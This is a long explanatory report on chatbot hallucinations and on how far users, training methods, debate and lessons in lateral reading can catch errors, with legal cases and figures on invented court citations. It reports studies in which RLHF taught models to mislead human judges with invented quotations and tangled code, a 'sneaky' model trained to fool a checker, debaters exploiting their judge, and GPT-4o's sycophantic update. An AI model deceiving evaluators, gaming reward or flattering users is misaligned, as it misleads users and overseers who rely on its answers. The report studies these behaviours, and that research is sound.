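In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used SimpleQA questions to test a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced both wrong and right answers in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every error penalty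 tested.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the double-answer method, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Their negative scores mean that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong, although at that penalty answering was worthwhile only when they were more than 75% likely to be right. They also scored below zero when the penalty was 9 points, where the threshold is 90%.

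Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model less for "I don't know" than for a right answer, but more than for a wrong one. A moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward sets this trade-off, much as a human reader's threshold for doubt does.

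### What chatbots do by default

Most public chatbots still give confident, eloquent answers by default, even when they are hallucinating, according to Li and colleagues' 2026 follow-up. For example, Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered a statistical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it didn't know or asked for context.

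Models differ in how often they abstain by default, as their results on SimpleQA show. The older o4-mini almost never abstained and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of the more cautious GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

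Newer models have replaced all of these, and OpenAI reports that its models of late 2026 make fewer factual errors. That lowers e, but it doesn't show that the models hedge or abstain on questions they would still get wrong. If they give wrong answers in the same confident tone as correct ones, users have no more help in finding the errors than before.

### When training rewards what looks right

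A model can also learn to make its errors harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss some errors, training rewards the answers that contain them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. Wen and colleagues compared how often people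 accepted wrong output before and after RLHF.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users in general | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

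Judges approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training than before, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The judges spent at least as much time on the output after training, so they had not become careless.

Training changed the wrong answers in ways that defeated common methods of checking. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. One judge accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people had to rely on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

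Wen and colleagues trained small models from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters, and their programming task used a stand-in for human approval rather than real ratings. The results show that approval and accuracy can diverge under ordinary training, but not that a current chatbot misleads people to the same extent. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem lay mainly in what the training rewarded.

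If developers train a model on users' approval, the errors users notice will tend to disappear and the ones they miss will remain. This is a particular problem for a plan that relies on users to catch errors, because r could fall even as the model improves.

### Showing the reasoning

Many chatbots can show the steps that led to an answer. In principle this helps, because a reader can find a bad step without knowing the right answer. But the reader has to understand the steps. Puppart and Aru's students saw ChatGPT's working and still often accepted answers with impossible steps.

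In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, showing participants a diagram of the reasoning steps reduced checking. Those who saw it opened a link for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% for those who saw only the answers, and searched the web less often (25% against 34%). One participant who saw the diagram explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

However, their remaining checks focused more on wrong answers. They searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, whereas people without any uncertainty display showed no significant difference. This focus may be why the diagram users' accuracy did not suffer. The diagram saved them some work but did not reduce the number of errors they accepted. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which showing people a model's multistep workflow made them more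 critical but overloaded them, and did not improve their performance.

Developers can also train a model to write steps that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and a larger one to write correct solutions that the small model would classify as right. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the larger model's solutions. Training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to follow.

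The same experiment included a "sneaky" model, which Kirchner and colleagues trained to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky model's solutions as training continued. A clear explanation therefore helps only if the training also rewards correct answers.

### Critiques by a second model

A second model can point out possible faults, so the user can check a few specific things instead of the whole answer. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic models found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

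Those reviewers knew how to program. Someone who can't read code, or doesn't know the history in question, has little basis for deciding between an answer and a criticism of it. False criticisms would also be common in ordinary use, just as false alarms would be with a fact-check button. Wen and colleagues add that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though they name Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques as an exception.

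### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might recognise it when an opponent pointed it out.

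*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single adviser argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one, and participants could question the adviser. The single adviser is closer to an ordinary chatbot, which gives one answer and defends it.

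*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19. The two experiments gave the following results:

| Experiment | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63% | 70% |
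| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The adviser could also make mistaken people more confident. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20% with a single adviser and 10% with a debate.

The larger gain, in Carro and colleagues' experiment, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have improved even if people had simply guessed again. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 with a single adviser. With groups of that size, the final gap of 9 points could be due to chance. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence on this point because its groups started close together and still ended 10 points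 apart.

Earlier results were mixed too. Carro and colleagues report that debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Otherwise, it has not consistently worked better than having judges answer directly. Short debates without full access to the information did not help in early tests.

A weaker model could judge the debate instead of the user, but this had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' tests. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Developers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In one, debate reduced a model's tendency to exploit flaws in the reward. In the other, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

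A more basic drawback of debate for everyday answers is that it presents an argument for a wrong answer alongside every right one. Participants in these experiments chose correctly 58% to 70% of the time after a debate. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who judged debates as well as they did would be right far more often by accepting every answer than by settling each one by debate. Debate makes more sense for the few answers on which a model is unsure. Even then, the user has a lot to read, since each of Carro and colleagues' debates ran to six statements of up to 100 words about a single claim.

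## Can people be taught to check?

Teaching is meant to change what users do with an answer, regardless of the chatbot or its interface. Teachers can explain how chatbots work and fail, teach a procedure for checking, or have people practise on answers with known errors. Of these approaches, only checking procedures have been tested in large school trials, and those trials used web pages and health claims rather than chatbot answers.

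### Explaining how chatbots fail

Users who read an explanation of hallucination learn that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. The explanation may therefore just make them more doubtful, as a four-minute text seems to have done in the Estonian experiment. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, cites a study with a similar result, in which people who knew more about AI trusted medical AI less, although people with more digital literacy trusted it more. The review also reports that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, while novices tend to reject AI and very heavy users may rely on it too much. But this last comparison is between different people, so it can't show that lessons would improve a novice's judgement.

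*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent reply can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it and revised it. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended, all in grades 8 and 9, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each pupil received three good suggested prompts and three that left out important information, without being told which were which.

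| What pupils did | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good suggested prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score on the problems (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop's clearest effect was on follow-up questions. Pupils who attended were also better at telling good prompts from poor ones (sensitivity of 0.53 against 0.28), but that difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed, rather than notice more of them. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores, so researchers may learn little about what pupils do from trials that rely on such ratings.

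Poor prompts usually led to vague or incomplete answers rather than false ones, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources. The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the pupils tested in each group may have differed in ability before the workshop.

### Lateral reading in schools

Lateral reading (leaving a page to see what others say about it) comes from studies of professional fact-checkers, who used it to judge unfamiliar websites better than historians and university students did. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested lessons in lateral reading in one American school district. Teachers gave six lessons over three months to 271 high school students, while 228 others had their usual government classes. The students who took the lessons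 improved significantly more. According to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), they doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites but still earned only half of the possible points.

*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,278 Canadian pupils who took a course called CTRL-F. Afterwards, they used lateral reading more than pupils in comparison classes, which some of the same teachers taught without the course. *The Evidence*, by CIVIX, which runs the course, gives the size of the change. *Measuring what matters* reports a similar rise among one American biology teacher's ninth-grade students, but had no comparison group.

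The longest follow-up is from a study of lessons in a different procedure. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 80 Kenyan schools either to teach a course on judging health claims or to carry on as usual. The course covered nine principles, including that small studies can mislead and that personal anecdotes are poor evidence.

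| Study | Lessons | Result soon afterwards | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues | Six of 50 minutes | Test scores doubled | – |
| CIVIX | CTRL-F course | Use of lateral reading rose from 11% to 59% | No erosion after six weeks |
| *Measuring what matters* | Five of an hour | Attempts at lateral reading rose from 7% to 61% | – |
| Chesire and colleagues | Ten of 40 minutes | 62% passed the test, compared with 34% without lessons | After a year, 53% passed, compared with 32% |

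These are large effects for a few hours of teaching. In Kenya, the taught students still scored about half a standard deviation higher than the others after a year. But students needed only nine right answers out of 18 to pass. Only 12% of the taught students reached the higher mark for mastery, compared with 2% of the others. More than a quarter of the students missed the later test.

Short courses don't always work. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites an hour-long media-literacy session in India that produced no measurable improvement. Practice may help. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) found that college students who attempted more of the online exercises responded better to a course in lateral reading, though keener students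 may have both attempted more exercises and responded better to the course.

Counting how many students read laterally has an advantage over counting how many dubious sites they reject, because students can reject a site out of suspicion alone, without opening a new tab to check it. But students who read laterally can still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Measuring what matters*, some students who looked into a website that denies human responsibility for climate change found that companies like Exxon Mobil funded it and took this as a sign that it was credible.

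The tests also asked students to evaluate a source, and some told them to use the internet. They therefore show what students can do when asked to check. This is evidence about v, the share of checks that reveal an error, but much weaker evidence about c, how often students would check without being asked.

### From web pages to chatbot answers

Lateral reading starts by asking who is behind a piece of information. A website may be run by an industry lobby or a respected university, but the company behind a chatbot is the same for every answer, so its reputation can't help users tell which answers are right.

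Other parts of the method transfer better to chatbot answers. The college students in Brodsky and colleagues' 2021 study learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find its original source and investigate who published it. Users need only the claim to look for trusted coverage. They can find the original source if the answer cites a page or names a document.

Looking up the publisher can give false reassurance. Copilot's outdated answer about a bird flu vaccine trial came from a BBC article, and a pupil who looked up the BBC would have found a reputable broadcaster and might have stopped there. Checking a chatbot's citation means reading the relevant passage closely, but lateral reading lessons encourage students to judge a site quickly without reading every word.

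Chatbots also remove a common cue to check. An unfamiliar website may prompt a trained student to search for its name, but a chatbot's right and wrong answers appear in the same familiar window. Lessons would need to give students another cue, such as whether a mistake would matter.

Some teaching materials already apply lateral reading to AI answers. In William & Mary's *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), pupils copy part of a Google AI summary, open two of its cited sources and find the passages it probably used. They then look for a search result that the summary did not cite. This lets them check both whether the summary misreports its sources and whether its selection of sources is one-sided. Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* and Mah's 60-minute lesson in *How do I fact-check AI search results?* also teach lateral reading. All three are lesson plans rather than trials, so they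 offer no evidence yet that pupils catch more errors.

### Practising on known errors

Practice could show people what a chatbot's mistakes look like. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends giving students output that is right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. Students also need an independent way to settle each case, such as running a test or reading the documentation.

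*VArsity* (2025) describes an exercise in which 30 power engineering students looked for three errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1 model. On average, the students found 56% of the errors. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student first solved the problem alone, got the same wrong answer as the chatbot and didn't know how to proceed. This student needed to know more about power engineering, and practice in doubting chatbots would not have helped. The exercise was a single test, so it can't show whether students improve with repetition.

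In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), students on a semester-long course said that running into a model's errors taught them to be more careful. Some had to think through a problem before consulting the AI, and one said this made the AI a tool for double-checking rather than something to trust automatically. These self-reports are weak evidence that the students got better at detecting errors.

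Feedback may also teach people less than expected. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), telling people after each judgement whether they were right has not improved their calibration, the match between how sure they are and how often they are right. Calibration differs from sensitivity, so feedback might still help people recognise particular kinds of error. A trial of this would need to test people on new right and wrong answers some weeks after the practice ended.

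### A month with an AI helper

People might also learn to check by watching a chatbot do it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) followed 67 American and British adults over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged four news headlines with pictures, half real and half fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

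The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on new items just after using it was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, although the week 0 measurement came just after people's first conversations with the chatbot.

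Judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. Performance on these fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The study therefore found no sign that people had learned to judge news better, but it did not establish that their lasting skill had declined.

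Sensitivity fell after people used the chatbot, almost entirely because they accepted more fake items, while they got no better at recognising real ones. They may have come to depend on the chatbot or been tired after a long conversation. Rani and colleagues had no comparison group doing the same task without AI, so they also can't rule out that people lost interest over the month. The researchers had removed beforehand the news items that the chatbot misjudged, so the study does not show how well people catch a chatbot's own errors.

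Rani and colleagues also compared what participants wrote about the chatbot in the first and last sessions. They classed 14 of the 67 (21%) as "Dependency Developers", who moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. One wrote that the chatbot had checked several sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". But the categories are loose, as they quote the same participant to illustrate the "Growing Skeptics", who became more critical of the AI. Another 18 participants became more confident that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole had not improved.

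The chatbot's style may matter, since people tended to do better on fake items after it asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). Danry told MIT News that chatbots that ask questions are better at teaching people to judge for themselves than those that give direct answers. But the correlation was one of many the researchers examined, and they did not assign the guiding questions at random.

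Jaidka and colleagues tested a chatbot that asks users questions in a randomised experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The false items were genuine photographs with misleading captions. The chatbot led people through five steps, including comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, and gave its verdict only at the end. Immediately afterwards, its users judged items slightly better than people who had received no correction (by about 0.1 standard deviations). A week later, that advantage had gone and their scores had fallen relative to the comparison group's, though the overall fall was not statistically significant. Users had only one session, so the result doesn't rule out that a longer course built on the same questions could help.

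### Teaching a whole user base

The possible benefit across all users depends on how many people take lessons, how much they learn and remember, and how often they use the method without a reminder:

Rise in c = share of users taught × gain in the test × share of the gain that lasts × share carried into daily use

CTRL-F raised the use of lateral reading by 48 percentage points. In the Kenyan trial, about 76% of the difference in pass rates remained after a year. Nobody has measured how much of this improvement would carry over to everyday chatbot use, so the table gives estimates for three possible amounts. All three estimates also assume that half of the extra checks reveal the error and that users avoid every error they find.

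| Share of users taught | Share carried into daily use | Rise in c (percentage points) | Extra errors stopped, per 100 that users miss when reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 37 | 18 |

Even if every user took the lessons and applied them as readily at home as in a test, the lessons would stop fewer than one in five of the errors that users miss when reading. Lessons that also made checks more successful would stop more. But most chatbot users would need the benefit to last much longer than a year, and Chesire and colleagues already think follow-up training is likely to be necessary.

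The first row is probably closer to what schools could achieve in the next few years, because most adults have left school and many teachers need training first. In the Kenyan trial, teachers who had received training and materials did much better on the test, with 30 of the 33 who took it reaching the mastery mark, compared with 7 of 34 in the other schools. In Britain, the exam board AQA reports in *Digitally native or digitally naïve?* (2026) that teachers want to teach digital literacy but feel under-prepared.

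Online courses can reach adults, and *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes one that teaches lateral reading in about an hour. However, a voluntary course may mostly attract people who already care about accuracy, and those who start with the weakest skills may gain least. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which one form of training worked mainly for people who already had higher digital literacy. If lessons about chatbots follow the same pattern, they will do little for inexperienced users, who were among the least likely to report errors in Li and colleagues' study.

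## Does the safety argument hold?

Developers already make users responsible for checking answers, whether or not anyone has taught them how. Giving users that responsibility makes chatbots safer only if they stop a large share of the errors that reach them.

### What developers ask of users

By accepting ChatGPT's terms, users agree to check its answers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, include the sentence "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Users must do this before they use or share an answer, and they agree not to treat answers as "a sole source of truth or factual information". Children can use ChatGPT from age 13 with a parent's permission, and they have the same duty to check as adults. Users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

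Users also carry most of the risk. Under OpenAI's terms, they rely on answers at their "sole risk", and where the law allows, the company limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, companies are "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of what they use. Microsoft went further in its October 2025 terms for Copilot, describing the chatbot as "for entertainment purposes only" and warning users not to rely on it for important advice, according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*. Developers also show short disclaimers on screen, but these have little proven effect on how often people check answers.

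Terms like these assign responsibility for errors but don't show that users will catch them. Developers have still released models with known error rates and left users to deal with the errors. OpenAI publishes such rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used its hallucination tests "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". It promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block future launches.

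### The case for leaving checks to users

Developers rarely set out a safety argument to go with these terms, but they could make a reasonable one. A user knows what an answer is for, which the developer usually doesn't know, because the same question about a dose of labetalol might come from a nursing student revising for an exam or from a patient holding the tablets. Users can therefore save their checking for the answers that matter, while a developer that held every answer to the standard a patient needs would withhold many harmless ones.

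Most errors also seem to do little harm, judging by the survey of students and workers by the Policy Institute at King's College London. Readers have always had to do some checking. Publishers and search engines don't guarantee every statement they pass on, and requiring them to would leave people with much less to read.

The comparison with books is weaker than it looks. A book has a named author and often an editor who checked it before publication. Every reader also sees the same text, so one who finds a mistake can warn the others. A search engine shows several sources side by side, which may be why participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' study chose the right car more often with ordinary search than with the AI tool. Readers of books and search results add their own checks to other people's, but a chatbot's user may be the only person who ever sees a particular answer.

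The survey of past problems also misses any error that people never noticed, even if they acted on the wrong answer and it did them great harm. Knowing the stakes helps users only if they then check the answer and the check works.

### Putting numbers into the formula

The formula for residual error shows how much protection users might provide. Nobody has measured all five quantities for the same users and chatbot, so the values below are only illustrative.

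| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| e, answers that are wrong | 5% | Assumed, though close to OpenAI's rate of major errors for gpt-5-thinking |
| r, errors recognised by reading | 15% | Loosely borrowed from the rate at which Li and colleagues' learners reported planted errors |
| c, missed errors that the user checks | 9% | Loosely borrowed from the share of Claude conversations in which users checked facts |
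| v, checks that reveal the error | 50% | Assumed |
| a, recognised errors the user avoids acting on | 90% | Assumed |

With these values:

Errors recognised: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.09 × 0.50 = 0.188

Errors stopped: 0.90 × 0.188 = 0.169

Residual error: 5% × (1 − 0.169) = 4.2%

Of every 100 errors, the user stops 13.5 by reading and another 3.4 by checking, or about a sixth in total. That leaves 4.2% of all answers both wrong and used.

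Neither borrowed value fits its place well, because the 15% already includes some checking and the 9% misses checks made outside the chat. It is therefore worth changing each value in turn while keeping the others fixed:

| Quantity | Values tried | Errors the user stops | Wrong answers used (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 2% to 10% | 17% throughout | 1.7% to 8.3% |
| r | 5% to 58% | 8% to 54% | 4.6% to 2.3% |
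| c | 1% to 55% | 14% to 35% | 4.3% to 3.3% |
| v | 10% to 90% | 14% to 20% | 4.3% to 4.0% |
| a | 50% to 100% | 9% to 19% | 4.5% to 4.1% |

The range for r is 5% to 58%. Denecke and Gabarron's participants caught 58% of errors in the study, and would catch 5% if they adjusted perfectly to errors being rare. The range for c is 1% to 55%. People clicked a source in Google's AI summary in 1% of searches, and 55% of Yazan and colleagues' participants opened an outside page for a given question. The ranges for e, v and a are assumptions.

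The model's own error rate has the largest effect on how many wrong answers people use. Among the terms that describe the user, r matters most, both because its range is so wide and because a change of the same size in r stops the most errors. Raising r by 10 percentage points from its starting value would stop 8.6 more errors in every 100, compared with 3.8 for c, 1.9 for a and 0.7 for v. Better checks would stop few additional errors because people check so rarely.

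Users stop about 3% of errors if all four user terms take their low values, and 79% if all four take their high values. Existing measurements can't rule out either figure for some group of users and some kind of question, so a developer can't assume that users provide substantial protection.

A developer could match the protection that users provide in the main example by making the model about 17% less likely to err. OpenAI reported a larger improvement for GPT-5.6 Luna, even on the less favourable sets of test prompts. But the two protections don't simply add up, since people may check less as the model improves.

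The formula also leaves out the right answers that users reject. The Estonian students had a sensitivity of about 0.5. A reader with that sensitivity who rejects 15% of wrong answers also rejects about 6% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, that reader would on average reject fewer than one wrong answer and almost six right ones.

### Checking more when it matters

An average of 9% is compatible with people ignoring small risks and checking when a mistake would be serious, as the argument assumes. But even if users checked 55% of their important answers, with the other values unchanged, they would stop only 35% of the serious errors.

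Even if users check every important answer, they stop only 52% of errors, because half of the checks fail. If 90% of checks worked, users would stop 82%. The share of checks that work, v, hardly matters when people check little, but it matters more than any other user term once they check everything. A feature that makes checks more reliable would therefore most help people who already check.

Users also have to recognise that an answer is important, and sometimes they judge this from the answer itself. A person who asks about chest pain and reads that it is nothing to worry about may conclude that little is at stake. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected bad advice about chest pain less often than bad advice about heartburn. Users may also give too little weight to harm that falls on other people.

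### Many users and the same mistake

Developers can also learn from their users collectively. If 20 people get the same wrong answer, and each independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

This looks far better than the protection one user gets. But a report helps later users, not the people who have already acted on the answer. At a 15% reporting rate, nearly six people on average would see the error without reporting it before someone did.

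The calculation also assumes that every error is equally easy to notice, but a mistake that convinces one reader will often convince others for the same reason. Suppose that for half of the errors, each user has a 30% chance of reporting the error, and that no one reports the rest. The average is still 15%, but 20 users would report only about half of the errors, and adding more users would hardly help.

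Mistaken reports of right answers would add to the developer's work. If each user wrongly reports 1% of right answers, a right answer seen by 20 users has an 18% chance of being reported at least once. If 20 users all saw the same 100 answers, they would report about 5 wrong ones and 17 right ones, and someone would have to separate the two.

Many errors will never reach 20 people in the same form. OpenAI's terms mention only that other users "may receive similar output". DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai, and a report about one would not have identified the other two. Developers can still use reports to find subjects on which a model does badly, but only if users notice some of the errors on those subjects.

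### When approval becomes a training signal

Rewarding a chatbot for good user feedback can make it worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In its account of the failure, OpenAI said the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

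Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call". User feedback then helped to reveal the problem during two days of monitoring, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The GPT-4o case concerned tone and agreement more than facts, but the same mechanism could reward factual errors. A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down and may well give it a thumbs-up. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. A developer can safely treat a thumbs-down as a reason to investigate an answer. Using approval as a measure of accuracy is much riskier, because it assumes that users can tell right answers from wrong ones.

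### Two rulings on the duty to check

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Air Canada argued that a customer should have checked what its chatbot said. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, but the airline did not accept applications after travel.

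The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee that day to ask how large the discount was, and nothing suggests that the employee mentioned the rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on its website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal wrote that the airline had given no reason for expecting customers to compare one page of its site with another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including fees and interest.

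The case also shows how late a report can come. Moffatt had been trying to get a refund for almost three months before sending the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023. An employee then replied that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia took the user's ability to check much more seriously. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes how, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and knew that ChatGPT tended to make things up. He found out within an hour and a half that the summary was false, according to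 Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. One of the court's three reasons was that a reasonable user in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated disclaimers, would not have believed the claim without trying to verify it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that defamation lawsuits of this kind have little future if disclaimers are enough to defeat them, but also thinks this case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance.

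The two rulings are consistent because both depended on what was reasonable for a person in the user's position. Air Canada's customer had no reason to think that one part of the company's website was less reliable than another, while Riehl had experience, warnings and knowledge of the case. A 14-year-old asking about an unfamiliar subject is in a very different position from Riehl, even if both have seen the same disclaimer.

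Both decisions are also narrow. *Moffatt* was a small claim about a company's statements on its own prices, and *Walters* was a defamation case in which the person harmed was not the user. Neither required evidence of how often ordinary users check chatbot answers, so we can't use these decisions to judge whether relying on users to check is safe.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check than almost any other users. They have a professional duty to do so, and they can lose money or their right to practise if they don't. A citation is also one of the easiest things to verify, because a lawyer who looks up an invented case in a legal database will not find it. For these reasons, v should be close to 100%.

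Yet courts keep finding invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts or tribunals found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,398 by May 2026. The total was 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

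Vaquill also counted who was responsible in the 1,492 American cases. Lawyers accounted for 587, and their numbers rose quickly:

| Year | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Another 885 cases involved people who represented themselves. They were ordinary users with a lot at stake, since a false citation could damage their own case. Unlike the lawyers, many of them may not have known how to look up a legal decision.

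These figures show that lawyers don't reliably check AI output, even when they have a clear duty to check, checking is easy and they risk punishment. The figures don't show what share of lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many used AI and removed its mistakes before filing. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI and more alert judges. The database also includes warnings and a few cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

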